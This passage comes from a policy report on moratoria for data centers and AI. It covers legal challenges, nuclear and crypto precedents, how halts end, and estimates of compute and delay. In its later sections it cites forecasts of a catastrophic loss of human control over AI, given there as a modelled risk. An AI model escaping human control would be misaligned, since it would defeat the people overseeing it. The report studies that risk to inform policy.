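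*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made these claims harder to win. California bars the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, and nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against out-of-state farms but argued that it controlled how those farms operated. The justices refused to strike down a law merely because it had large effects in other states. They split over whether to weigh the law's costs against its benefits, but a majority ruled against the producers.

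A construction moratorium affects other states less than California's pork rule does. New York's moratorium applies equally to Ohio and New York companies, and both may still build in Ohio. WilmerHale expects developers to raise the commerce clause, but none of the suits described here appears to depend on it.

Exemptions are probably the most vulnerable part of a moratorium, since a state that exempted in-state companies would invite a lawsuit. New York exempts Empire AI, the research computing consortium, but the Supreme Court has allowed states to favor public bodies over private ones, as in *United Haulers v. Oneida-Herkimer* (2007). A state could also face a challenge if it tried to keep its electricity within its borders, which the Court stopped New Hampshire from doing with hydropower in 1982.

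### Federal moves against state AI laws

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order meant to replace state AI laws with a single national policy. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over such laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. The order also called for a bill that would preempt state AI laws.

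An executive order cannot preempt a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new one.

The order said that the proposed bill should not preempt state laws on child safety, on how states themselves buy and use AI, or on "AI compute and data center infrastructure", apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. This exemption covers only the bill, so the task force could still sue over a data center moratorium if it had a legal basis. The exception for permitting reforms also leaves room for a bill that overrides a state freeze by requiring faster permits for all large projects.

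The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress made a similar distinction. They would let states keep their zoning power over where AI infrastructure goes but bar them from regulating AI development, which the administration considers inherently interstate and a matter of national security.

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law broadly preempting state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add similar language to the annual defense bill failed in December 2025. If another proposal advances, its effect on data center moratoria will depend mostly on its definitions. A ban on state laws "regulating artificial intelligence models" would probably not cover a 50 MW permit rule, but a ban on laws that restrict AI "infrastructure" would.

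State freezes on grid connections are more open to court challenge because federal law already covers the interstate transmission system. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set the terms on which customers with loads above 20 MW connect to that system. A federal rule setting those terms could displace a state freeze on such connections but would not affect environmental permits or zoning.

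### Why a rule about electricity is safer

One state might pause data centers above 50 MW to protect the grid, while another pauses any site that trains large AI models because it fears what the models might do. Both rules could stop the same building. But the first regulates electricity, as states have done for a century, and courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to displace state law there. The administration has also said it will leave that kind of rule alone.

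A state that banned training AI models would be doing what the White House wants to forbid, and developers would have more legal arguments to use against it. WilmerHale lists the First Amendment among the likely grounds for future suits, and a company could argue that the ban restricts both the writing of software and the speech the model produces. The federal government could also claim an interest in national AI policy that it does not have in a town's water supply. None of these arguments is certain to win, and *National Pork Producers* would help the state defend against an interstate commerce claim. But the state could spend years defending the law, while a rule about electricity would probably face only ordinary land-use challenges.

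A moratorium's wording could affect whether a future federal law on AI would preempt it. Vermont's bill, which would pause "AI data centers", would be easier to describe as an AI law than New York's order, even though both concern large electricity users. Legislators who worry that Congress will one day preempt state AI laws, as federal law already preempts state regulation of nuclear safety, would do better to define data centers by megawatts and not mention AI.

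### Can a utility refuse one kind of customer?

In December 2022 the cabinet of British Columbia, Canada, directed the province's utilities regulator to let BC Hydro, the publicly owned electric company, stop serving new crypto mining projects for 18 months. The freeze held up 21 projects that had asked for 1,403 MW. Conifex Timber, a forestry company that had planned to host miners, sued, arguing that a utility must serve customers without undue discrimination and that the cabinet had no power to order otherwise.

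Justice Michael Tammen of the provincial Supreme Court ruled against Conifex in February 2024, finding the pause reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. The province had argued that miners would use a great deal of power and create few jobs. The Court of Appeal dismissed Conifex's appeal in 2025, and no further appeal appears to be pending. The case is therefore the most settled of the disputes over halting energy-intensive computing, though the rulings have no legal force in the United States.

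The British Columbia result depended heavily on a provincial law that lets the cabinet give the regulator binding directions. Most U.S. governors have no such power over their utility commissions, and Canada's constitution, unlike the U.S. Constitution, has no takings clause. U.S. utilities also have to justify treating one class of customer differently. Miners in Grant County, Washington, challenged a special rate that their public utility district set for new and risky industries, and lost in federal court in 2020 and on appeal in 2021. But charging a riskier customer more is easier to justify than refusing service. A utility that turned away AI developers while connecting steel mills that use as much power would have to explain why a megawatt used for AI strains the grid more.

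In late 2025, British Columbia went further and moved to make its refusal of new miners permanent. It also moved to ration power for data centers through a competition, with 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centers every two years. The province treats AI as a separate class of customer, but it limits how much power the industry can add rather than excluding it.

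## What has ended past moratoria, and which ending conditions work?

Courts have ended only a few moratoria. More often, a moratorium expires, or the government that imposed it writes permanent rules or changes its mind. How well an ending condition works depends on who can meet it, whether people can tell that it has been met, and what happens if nobody acts.

| Ending condition | Example | Who controls it | Can anyone measure it? | If nobody acts |
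|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | New York mining law, 2022 | Nobody, once it is law | Yes | The halt ends |
| A completed study | New York data center order, 2026 | The agency writing the study | Yes, though not the study's quality | The halt continues |
| New rules in force | Plattsburgh, New York, 2018 | Mostly the government that imposed the halt | Yes | The halt continues, unless it has a fallback date |
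| A finding that depends on an outside body | California nuclear law, 1976 | The outside body, then the state agency | Only if the law defines the test | The halt continues |
| A popular vote | Maine's nuclear law | Whoever can call the vote, then the voters | Yes | The halt continues |
| A fresh act of the legislature | Federal data center bill, 2026 | The legislature | Yes | The halt continues |

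The last column matters most. Delay helps the companies that want to build if the moratorium has a fixed end date, but under every other condition it helps the people who want the halt to last.

Requiring a new act of the legislature to end a moratorium adds little, because legislators can already repeal any ordinary statute by majority vote. The federal bill's published summary, *Section by Section*, lists what a law ending the freeze must contain, including a right for local communities to reject data centers. But a later Congress could ignore the list and lift the freeze, because one Congress cannot bind the next. Hawaii's rule on nuclear plants is stronger because the state constitution requires a two-thirds vote of both houses to approve one, according to *Nuclear Moratoriums 101*, a guide from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby.

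### The other states' nuclear moratoria

Rhode Island restricted new reactors in 1974 and California in 1976. Twelve more states followed, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute lists 16 states, including New York, where the restriction now covers only Long Island. Many of these laws barred new plants until there was a way to dispose of nuclear waste. Since 2016, seven states have repealed or loosened their laws.

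| State | What the law had required | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | A licensed disposal site with room for the state's waste, and a benefit to ratepayers | Repealed in 2016 |
| Kentucky | A federally approved means of disposal | In 2017, a plan for safe storage became enough |
| Montana | A statewide vote on each plant | Repealed in 2021 |
| West Virginia | A working national disposal site, and proof that the plant made economic sense | Repealed in 2022 |
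| Connecticut | A federally approved means of disposal | In 2022, exempted the site of the existing Millstone plant; in 2025, let towns vote to host advanced reactors |
| Illinois | A federally approved means of disposal | In 2023, agreed to allow reactors of up to 300 MW from 2026; repealed the rest in January 2026 |
| New Jersey | A disposal method approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | In April 2026, safe storage that meets NRC rules became enough |

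The legislatures ended these moratoria because they gave up waiting for a permanent disposal site, not because any waste condition was met. New Jersey called its disposal requirement an outdated standard that nobody could meet, as World Nuclear News' *Three US states pave way for new nuclear* reported, and replaced it with the kind of storage that existing plants already use. Kentucky had made the same change nine years earlier. In 1978, Montana voters passed an initiative that required a vote, and the legislature later removed that requirement without asking them.

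Illinois's position changed fastest. Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023, agreed later that year to a version limited to small reactors, and by August 2025 supported full repeal, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' survey *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). The federal government came no closer to approving a disposal site in those two years. But demand for electricity grew, much of it from data centers. *Democratic governors turn to nuclear power as response to energy crunch* (Tomich, 2026) quotes the political scientist Barry Rabe, who thinks billions of dollars in federal support for nuclear power also attracted governors like Pritzker.

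As of early December 2026, no company appears to have ordered a reactor for any of the seven states. Wisconsin repealed its moratorium ten years ago and Kentucky nine years ago, and Kentucky still has no nuclear plant. In September 2026 the federal government issued its first construction permit for a small modular reactor, as Rowe (2026) reported in *US approves first small modular nuclear reactor construction permit*. The permit went to a project in Tennessee, which had no moratorium.

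Illinois and New Jersey are trying to get reactors by other means. Pritzker has ordered Illinois to pursue at least 2,000 MW of new nuclear capacity, with construction expected to begin by 2033, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Understanding Nuclear Moratoriums*. According to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026), New Jersey passed a second law in July 2026 to procure at least 1,100 MW. Its regulators have until mid-2028 to approve a project. Reactors take more than a decade to plan and build, so the newest repeals may yet lead to some. But legislators who expected companies to come forward after a repeal have so far been disappointed.

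Eight states still restrict new nuclear plants: California, Hawaii, Maine, Massachusetts, Minnesota, Oregon, Rhode Island and Vermont. Rhode Island and Vermont require their legislatures to approve a plant. Maine, Massachusetts and Oregon each require both a statewide vote and a solution for nuclear waste. Maine's waste test is harder than California's, since a permanent disposal site must be operating by the time the plant is finished. Minnesota's law is an outright ban, as the U.S. Department of Energy says, because it forbids the state's utility commission to approve a new nuclear plant and names nothing that would change that. The Nuclear Energy Institute incorrectly describes Minnesota as waiting for a disposal site too.

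*States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (Kaufman, 2026) reported in March that five states were weighing bills to overturn their bans. Of those, only New Jersey appears to have passed one, while California opted for a study instead. Hawaii had already finished a study in December 2025 that advised keeping its restriction. In New York, Governor Hochul wants 5,000 MW of new nuclear power, but the chair of the state Senate's energy committee planned to propose a two-year moratorium on nuclear projects, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

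### Plattsburgh reopens to miners

Plattsburgh, a small city in northern New York, owns its electric utility and has a quota of cheap power. In January 2018, cryptocurrency miners helped push the city over its quota, and residential bills rose by more than 6%, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Plattsburgh ends crypto-mining ban* (2019). Residents also complained of noise. On March 15, 2018, the city's Common Council imposed an 18-month moratorium on approving commercial mining operations. The council could end it sooner if it decided the law had served its purposes.

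Four days later the state's Public Service Commission approved a new tariff, Rider A, that made miners pay for the extra power the city had to buy. In October the council adopted zoning rules for mining, along with heat and noise limits and fire suppression requirements. The City of Plattsburgh's *Public Safety Committee Minutes* (2019) record a draft resolution that cited both measures as grounds for ending the moratorium. The council voted 5–1 to lift it in early 2019, about half a year ahead of schedule.

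Two existing miners kept running during the moratorium but could not expand, according to WAMC's *Plattsburgh Ends Cryptocurrency Moratorium*. The largest miner drew about 11.5 MW and employed very few people, and Peter Ensel, the councilor who voted no, feared that miners would use up power that a factory might need. The new rules did not address this concern.

Plattsburgh's ending condition worked because the city named a few specific problems and could solve most of them itself. It needed the state only for the tariff, which came almost at once. The reopening was also an easy test because Bitcoin had lost about four fifths of its value since its December 2017 peak. WAMC's *Plattsburgh Lifts Cryptocurrency Moratorium* reported that Patrick McFarlin, the councilor who proposed ending the halt, did not expect an influx of miners.

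The 2018 rules covered little besides mining. In August 2026 Plattsburgh's mayor proposed a new 12-month pause that would cover AI computing, cloud computing and data centers as well as mining, starting at 300 kilowatts, less than a hundredth of the threshold in New York's statewide order. Under the proposed text, published in the City of Plattsburgh's *Public Hearing* (2026), the city need not complete every study before the pause expires. The council was due to vote on the proposal on October 15, according to *Plattsburgh Common Council considering temporary moratorium on “certain high energy use facilities”* (Bradley, 2026).

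### Dublin gets a connection policy

Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, said a moratorium on data centers would be inappropriate, then imposed something very close to one. In November 2021 it told the grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if this suited the electricity system's needs. The criteria were so strict that they amounted to a moratorium, according to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the law firm William Fry. In January 2022 the national broadcaster, RTÉ, described a decision by EirGrid, which runs the transmission grid, as in effect a six-year ban on new data centers in the Dublin region. Projects that already had connection agreements could go ahead.

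Because neither body had published an ending condition, nobody outside them knew exactly what the policy was. The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency that recruits foreign companies, called EirGrid's chief executive to object and believed afterwards that EirGrid would still consider Dublin applications one by one. Newspapers reported that EirGrid had reversed its position, but the industry's relief did not last.

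Ireland's regulator, the CRU, published a draft policy in February 2025 and the final one on December 12. Any new data center must now have generators or batteries that can meet its full demand, and must supply power to the grid when needed, according to Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers*. Applications made before December 12 stay under the old rules, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026). The regulator had never admitted to a moratorium, so *The CRU Publishes its Decision on New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* presented the change as an update to its existing policy.

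It is doubtful how far Dublin has reopened. The grid operators published their detailed procedures in 2026, and EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) applies to nearly every new data center applying to connect to the transmission system. The operators also had to publish which parts of the grid are short of capacity. *New data centre connection rules*, a guide by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes Dublin as "currently entirely constrained". A developer there now knows what to build to apply, but may meet every published term and still have to wait. Singapore also ended its pause by rationing.

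Plattsburgh's halt lasted about a year and Ireland's about four. Ireland had the harder problem because a new policy could not by itself add transmission lines, and its regulator had no fallback date pushing it to act. But in both places, the body that could write the new rules was close to the body that wanted the halt to end, and it wrote them. Many local governments in the United States likewise rescind their data center moratoria or let them lapse once permanent standards exist, according to WilmerHale, which advises developers that those standards may matter more than the pause.

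### Two opposite failures

New York's mining moratorium expired before the study it required was finished. California's nuclear moratorium has lasted half a century because the federal government has never met the law's condition on waste disposal. The drafters of both laws misjudged how long other government bodies would take to act.

The flaws in the two laws left opposite sides needing new legislation. In New York, supporters of the halt had to persuade the legislature to renew it and failed, while in California, people who wanted reactors had to persuade the legislature to loosen the law and nearly always failed. Because most bills fail, whatever they propose, the default written into a moratorium usually becomes the outcome.

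A drafter can guard against both mistakes by combining conditions. The halt could end a few months after the study is final, but no later than a set date unless legislators vote to extend it. This keeps the halt from lapsing by accident because an agency is slow, and keeps an impossible condition from prolonging it for decades. Cleveland did something similar on a small scale in July 2026, when its council paused new standalone data centers for three months, with the option to extend the pause by up to three more, according to the City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026).

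When a moratorium has an outer limit, opponents of new rules can delay the study until the limit passes and the old rules return. A limit therefore works best where the agency gets money and staff on the day the halt begins, which New York's mining law did not ensure.

### Was a lasting halt what supporters wanted?

A defender of California's law could reply that it has worked as intended. It barred new reactors until the country had a way to dispose of their waste, and the country still has none, so the halt should still be in place. Some supporters of Proposition 15, the harsher 1976 ballot measure, wanted nuclear expansion to stop altogether, and groups such as the Sierra Club still campaign to keep the law.

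The reply is fair for those groups but much weaker for the legislature, which offered the law as the mild alternative to a measure that voters then rejected by two to one. The Nuclear Energy Institute says states designed most of these laws as temporary safeguards. The institute has an obvious interest in saying so, but a legislature that wanted a permanent ban could have written one, as Minnesota's did. The people who wanted a ban in California got one through a law that its other supporters expected to end sooner.

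The moratoria have also protected their supporters less than their age suggests. For most of their history, hardly any utility wanted to build a reactor, so legislators gave up nothing by keeping them. Illinois and New Jersey dropped their waste conditions soon after their governors decided they wanted new plants. California's legislature has held firmer, even though data centers have strengthened the case for repeal. So an open-ended condition can survive pressure, but it didn't in several of the states where somebody powerful wanted it repealed.

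A halt to AI would face that pressure from its first day, because companies are trying to build data centers as fast as they can get power. Utilities, by contrast, had nearly stopped ordering reactors by the time California passed its moratorium.

### How would a pause on AI end?

The March 2023 open letter asked laboratories to pause for at least six months. Six months is easy to measure, but any laboratory that agreed could have resumed when the time was up, whether or not anyone had made the work safer. The federal data center bill instead relies on a later act of Congress to end its moratorium. The bill's ban on chip exports would lift separately for each country that passed laws to protect people from AI's dangers, workers from its effects and the environment from damage. That condition depends on outside bodies even more than California's does, since each foreign government would control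 whether the ban lifted for its country.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 letter, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 71,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

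The closest precedents are the nuclear laws of Maine, Massachusetts and Oregon, which also pair a technical test with public consent. But those laws specify who decides. In Maine, voters approve or reject the plant, and the state's utility commission certifies the disposal method. The statement doesn't specify who would certify either of its conditions.

Its supporters answer that it was never meant as a draft law. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the arguments in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, in the days after the statement appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, called it common sense and said much work remained. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said people rightly called for a ban on child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". This argument works for a petition, but a legislature that wanted to enact the statement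 would still have to write the definitions.

A country could fairly easily write the public support condition into law by requiring a referendum and setting the majority needed. Opinion polls are a poorer test because the results depend on the wording, though in the institute's own polling so far, 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% preferred the status quo. It is harder to decide whose support counts, since the statement names no country and nobody can hold a worldwide vote.

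Scientific consensus is much harder to certify. Sundesert's supporters could cite the American Physical Society's study, but California's law required a federal agency's approval. A law based on the statement would have to specify whether experts or officials decide whether consensus exists, and if experts, which ones. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that want to build it, and a panel that excluded them would lose much of the relevant knowledge.

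The experts would also have to agree on a prediction. Engineers can study the rock at a waste site before burying anything there, but nobody can examine a superintelligence before it exists, and the results of tests on weaker systems might not apply to it. Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers can at most reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A law could set a maximum risk and name a panel to estimate it, but scientists who disagree about the risk today would still disagree on the panel.

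Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the statement, wrote that he would have kept quiet if it had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about waiting until superintelligence had been proven safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he had read that clause as a concession to people like Ball. Ball's concern is justified, because AI researchers might need to build more capable systems to learn how to control them, and the ban might forbid that. California's utilities could do nothing to produce a federal disposal method, but finding one did not require them to build reactors. A workable version of the ban would have to specify which research may continue.

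So no one could certify that the statement's conditions, as written, had been met. A careful law could make it possible to certify the public condition and to argue about whether the scientific one had been met, but the ban would probably still have no end in sight. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone can accept that outcome. They have more reason to fear what happened in New Jersey, where legislators who wanted reactors replaced a test that nobody could pass with one that existing plants already met. A rule like Hawaii's, which requires a two-thirds vote to lift the halt, would help prevent that, while a stricter scientific test would not.

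## How much would a halt to data center building slow AI?

A halt to building data centers would limit how much computing power companies add each year, but they could keep using what they have already installed. How much this slowed AI would depend on what they could do with that computing power.

### The stock and the flow

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running, if installation takes three months. The stock of AI chips had tripled in a year. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of it.

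Forecasts of US data center growth cover data centers of every kind. Goldman Sachs expects them to draw 41 gigawatts (GW) in 2026 and 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. It assumes that US capacity will more than double in the two years to the end of 2027, to about 95 GW. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, expects capacity to double in three years and counts more than 700 planned US sites totaling 45 GW, according to *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026).

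Developers announce far more data centers than they build. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* put the disclosed US pipeline at 241 GW, with only a third under active development. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that developers had asked to connect 474 GW of projects in Texas, more than five times the state's record peak demand, but that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans. A freeze slows AI only by stopping projects that would otherwise have opened, so a count of blocked applications overstates its effect.

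A freeze on permits would also take a long time to have an effect. Very large data centers take one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, so sites that already have permits would keep opening for a year or two. The federal bill would act sooner because it stops construction itself. Some projects would be late even without a halt. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late.

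### Converting megawatts to compute

At full speed, a 50 MW data center could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. Real training runs are slower, and a more careful estimate starts with the power each chip needs. A common round figure for an H100-class chip is 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including cooling. The chip alone draws 700 watts, according to *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a research note from the Japanese bank MUFG. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies a chip's draw by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server and the network, and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses at an AI site, which gives 1.45 kW.

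A 50 MW site then works out as follows:

- 50,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 36,000 chips
- 36,000 chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × ⅓ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second
- 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second × 8.64 million seconds (100 days) ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The factor of one third is utilization, the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. It is low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Utilization is the least certain input. If it were one half, the site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 65 days. The power figure matters less, though a site needs more cooling at peak load. For newer systems, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.44 to estimate a site's peak power, and applying that multiplier to the H100 would cut the number of chips to about 29,000.

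Newer chips do more computation with the same power. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025, each perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400 MW site could hold at most 2,154 racks of 72 chips, or about 2.6 kW per chip. On that basis, a 50 MW site would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 72 days. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, should shorten this further, partly because sites built for it should put more than 90% of their power into computing equipment, according to MUFG.

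| Site | H100-class chips | FLOP in 100 days | Blackwell chips | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 14,000 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 7,800 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 50 MW | 36,000 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 19,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |
| 635 MW (the Massena proposal) | 450,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 250,000 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

A data center just under the 20 MW threshold in the federal bill and New York's unsigned act could still match the computation used to train GPT-4, the level that the 2023 open letter asked laboratories not to exceed. Outside estimates put that training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take such a site about 50 days with H100s or 36 with Blackwell chips. The federal bill's clause on AI work "at scale" might still cover the site.

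The leading companies now work on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a data center in Tennessee, would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and that the largest training run would need 2.5 million within two years. A 50 MW site has less than 3% of Colossus 2's capacity. Thresholds of 20 or 50 MW therefore stop new sites of the size that frontier training uses. But companies could still answer users' questions and test research ideas at many small sites, and keep the largest ones for training.

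### Getting more from the same buildings

Under most freezes, operators could still replace old chips with better ones. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which also implies that compute per megawatt grew by about 40% a year. Its *Estimation* page assumes slower growth of 26%. At those rates, replacing four-year-old chips would give an operator between 2.5 and 3.8 times as much compute on the same power.

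The gain would start small, because the stock tripled in 2025, leaving two thirds of it less than a year old at the end of that year. Many older buildings would also need new cooling to hold Blackwell racks, which draw about 145 kW each, according to ChinaTalk. The federal bill's freeze on upgrades might block that work. Companies could not easily rent empty space instead, since vacancy in the main US markets had fallen to 1.4% by mid-2026 (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*).

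A laboratory could also move machines from serving customers to research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models a laboratory racing toward expert-level AI. It assumes, without measuring, that the laboratory normally puts 50% of its compute into making models more capable, 5% into safety and the rest into serving customers. If these shares are roughly right, a laboratory that cut off all its customers would have 1.9 times as much compute for capability research. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, so that is about half a year of growth. The laboratory would also lose the revenue that pays for its machines, so it would probably shift only some of them.

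Buying compute from weaker competitors is cheaper than turning customers away. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could double their compute without anyone building new data centers. Epoch AI reported that Anthropic had already agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s.

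Better algorithms are the largest potential gain and the hardest to predict. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the effect of a given amount of training compute by about 3.5 a year, with a margin of error from about 2 to 37. Companies also get more out of a finished model by giving it better tools, instructions and automatic checks, which takes little compute.

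The effect of a freeze depends mainly on whether algorithms would keep improving at that rate. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which use the same chips as other AI work. If progress is limited by experiments, a freeze on compute growth would soon slow algorithms too, but if it is limited by good ideas, algorithms could improve for years on existing machines, especially once AI systems do much of the research.

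### How long would the delay be?

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much a single state's freeze would delay AI. The delay would probably be days or weeks. If a state permanently removed 5% of the world's AI compute, none of it reappeared elsewhere, and compute tripled each year, the rest of the world would make up the loss in about 17 days (0.95 × 3ᵗ = 1, with *t* in years). That is a larger loss than New York is likely to cause.

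A freeze everywhere would slow AI far more. Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete half the time, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They argue that task length grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve that of task length. To check, they compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, task length rose with compute in nearly a straight line, with some flattening at the top. They applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting projection, tasks that take a person a month come within reach in 2033 instead of 2029.

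The same rule gives a rough estimate of the effect of a worldwide freeze on new sites. If only chip replacement continued, compute would grow at most about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3-fold. Task length would then grow at about 30% of its former rate (ln 1.4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.31). A freeze in the United States alone would slow growth less, because the country has just over half of the world's data center capacity.

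Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve only as fast as experiment compute allows. When they also modeled the contribution of human researchers, halving compute growth slowed progress by 45% instead of 50%. Their model excludes what some forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed set of machines. If that is possible, a freeze on data center building would slow AI much less than their rule suggests.

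The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes AI systems speeding up research in its model. One milestone it tracks is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In an informal 2026 run of the model, stopping all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delayed the milestone from 2030 to 2039 and lengthened the time from there to superintelligence from 16 months to more than five years. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed the milestone by only about a year, because the laboratories would already have most of the compute they needed.

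The benefit of a freeze therefore falls quickly with each year of waiting. The group's forecasts have also moved earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. A freeze that began in 2027 would now start closer to the milestone and delay it by fewer years. The model's freeze was also stricter than any real one, since it stopped compute growth everywhere at once, including growth from new chips in existing data centers.

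### Would a pause store up a sudden jump?

Critics of pauses often warn of a compute overhang, in which chips, money and ideas pile up during a halt and produce a burst of progress when it ends. Gan models this with a scenario in which compute quadruples every year and each quadrupling doubles research speed. Without a pause, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly everything in 18 months. If a laboratory stops its research for the first 12 months while its compute keeps growing, it resumes at twice its original speed and finishes in month 23, only five months later than it would have without the pause.

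Under a freeze on data center construction, by contrast, research continues while the stock of machines stops growing. The first row of this table follows from Gan's formula for a pause. The other rows apply his equation for progress to halts he did not study.

| One-year halt at the start of the 18 months | Finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research stops, compute keeps growing | Month 23 | 5 months |
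| Compute stops growing, research continues, and growth later resumes from the lower level | Month 25 | 7 months |
| The same, but all the missing compute arrives when the halt ends | Month 20 | 2 months |
| Research and compute growth both stop, and growth later resumes from the lower level | Month 30 | 12 months |

The overhang from a building freeze is the difference between the second and third rows. It would be large if chip factories kept running at full speed, companies stored the chips, and developers spent the freeze securing land, power plants and grid connections. A freeze on permits alone, like New York's, allows most of that.

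Any jump in AI progress after a building freeze would be small if chipmakers cut production because customers had nowhere to install the chips. Storing chips is also expensive, since a stored chip falls about 40% further behind the newest ones in efficiency each year. Developers could not catch up quickly either, because a large data center takes at least a year to build. The delay from a short building freeze would probably be closer to seven months than to two. A ban on training that let construction continue would be more likely to end in a jump.

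A jump is not necessarily more dangerous than steady progress. Gan's scenario starts from a 75% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI during the 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project. He asks what a one-year pause would do if safety research achieved nothing. A pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the laboratory waits with a fairly safe model and then spends less time with each of the more dangerous ones. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the laboratory waits with a dangerous model.

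This result depends on Gan's stated assumption that the danger of each advance depends on how far capability moves, not how fast. Nobody has measured whether fast change is more dangerous in itself, but if it is, because developers and governments have less time to notice problems, then catching up quickly could make an early pause harmful too.

### Buying time

Senator Bernie Sanders's office says the federal bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up". The best argument for the bill is that no company can slow down alone. The office's press release cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. It also cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said much the same about slowing down. A federal law would bind every company in the country, and inspectors can see a construction site more easily than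 a training run.

The value of a pause depends on how people use the time. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause in which the laboratory moves its research compute to safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points, compared with less than five when safety research achieves nothing. He estimated the productivity of safety research by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, so the exact size of the gain means little. But the federal bill would not move any compute to safety work. It would rely on Congress to pass rules before the freeze ended, and the laboratories could spend the freeze looking for better algorithms.

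### Is a building freeze too indirect?

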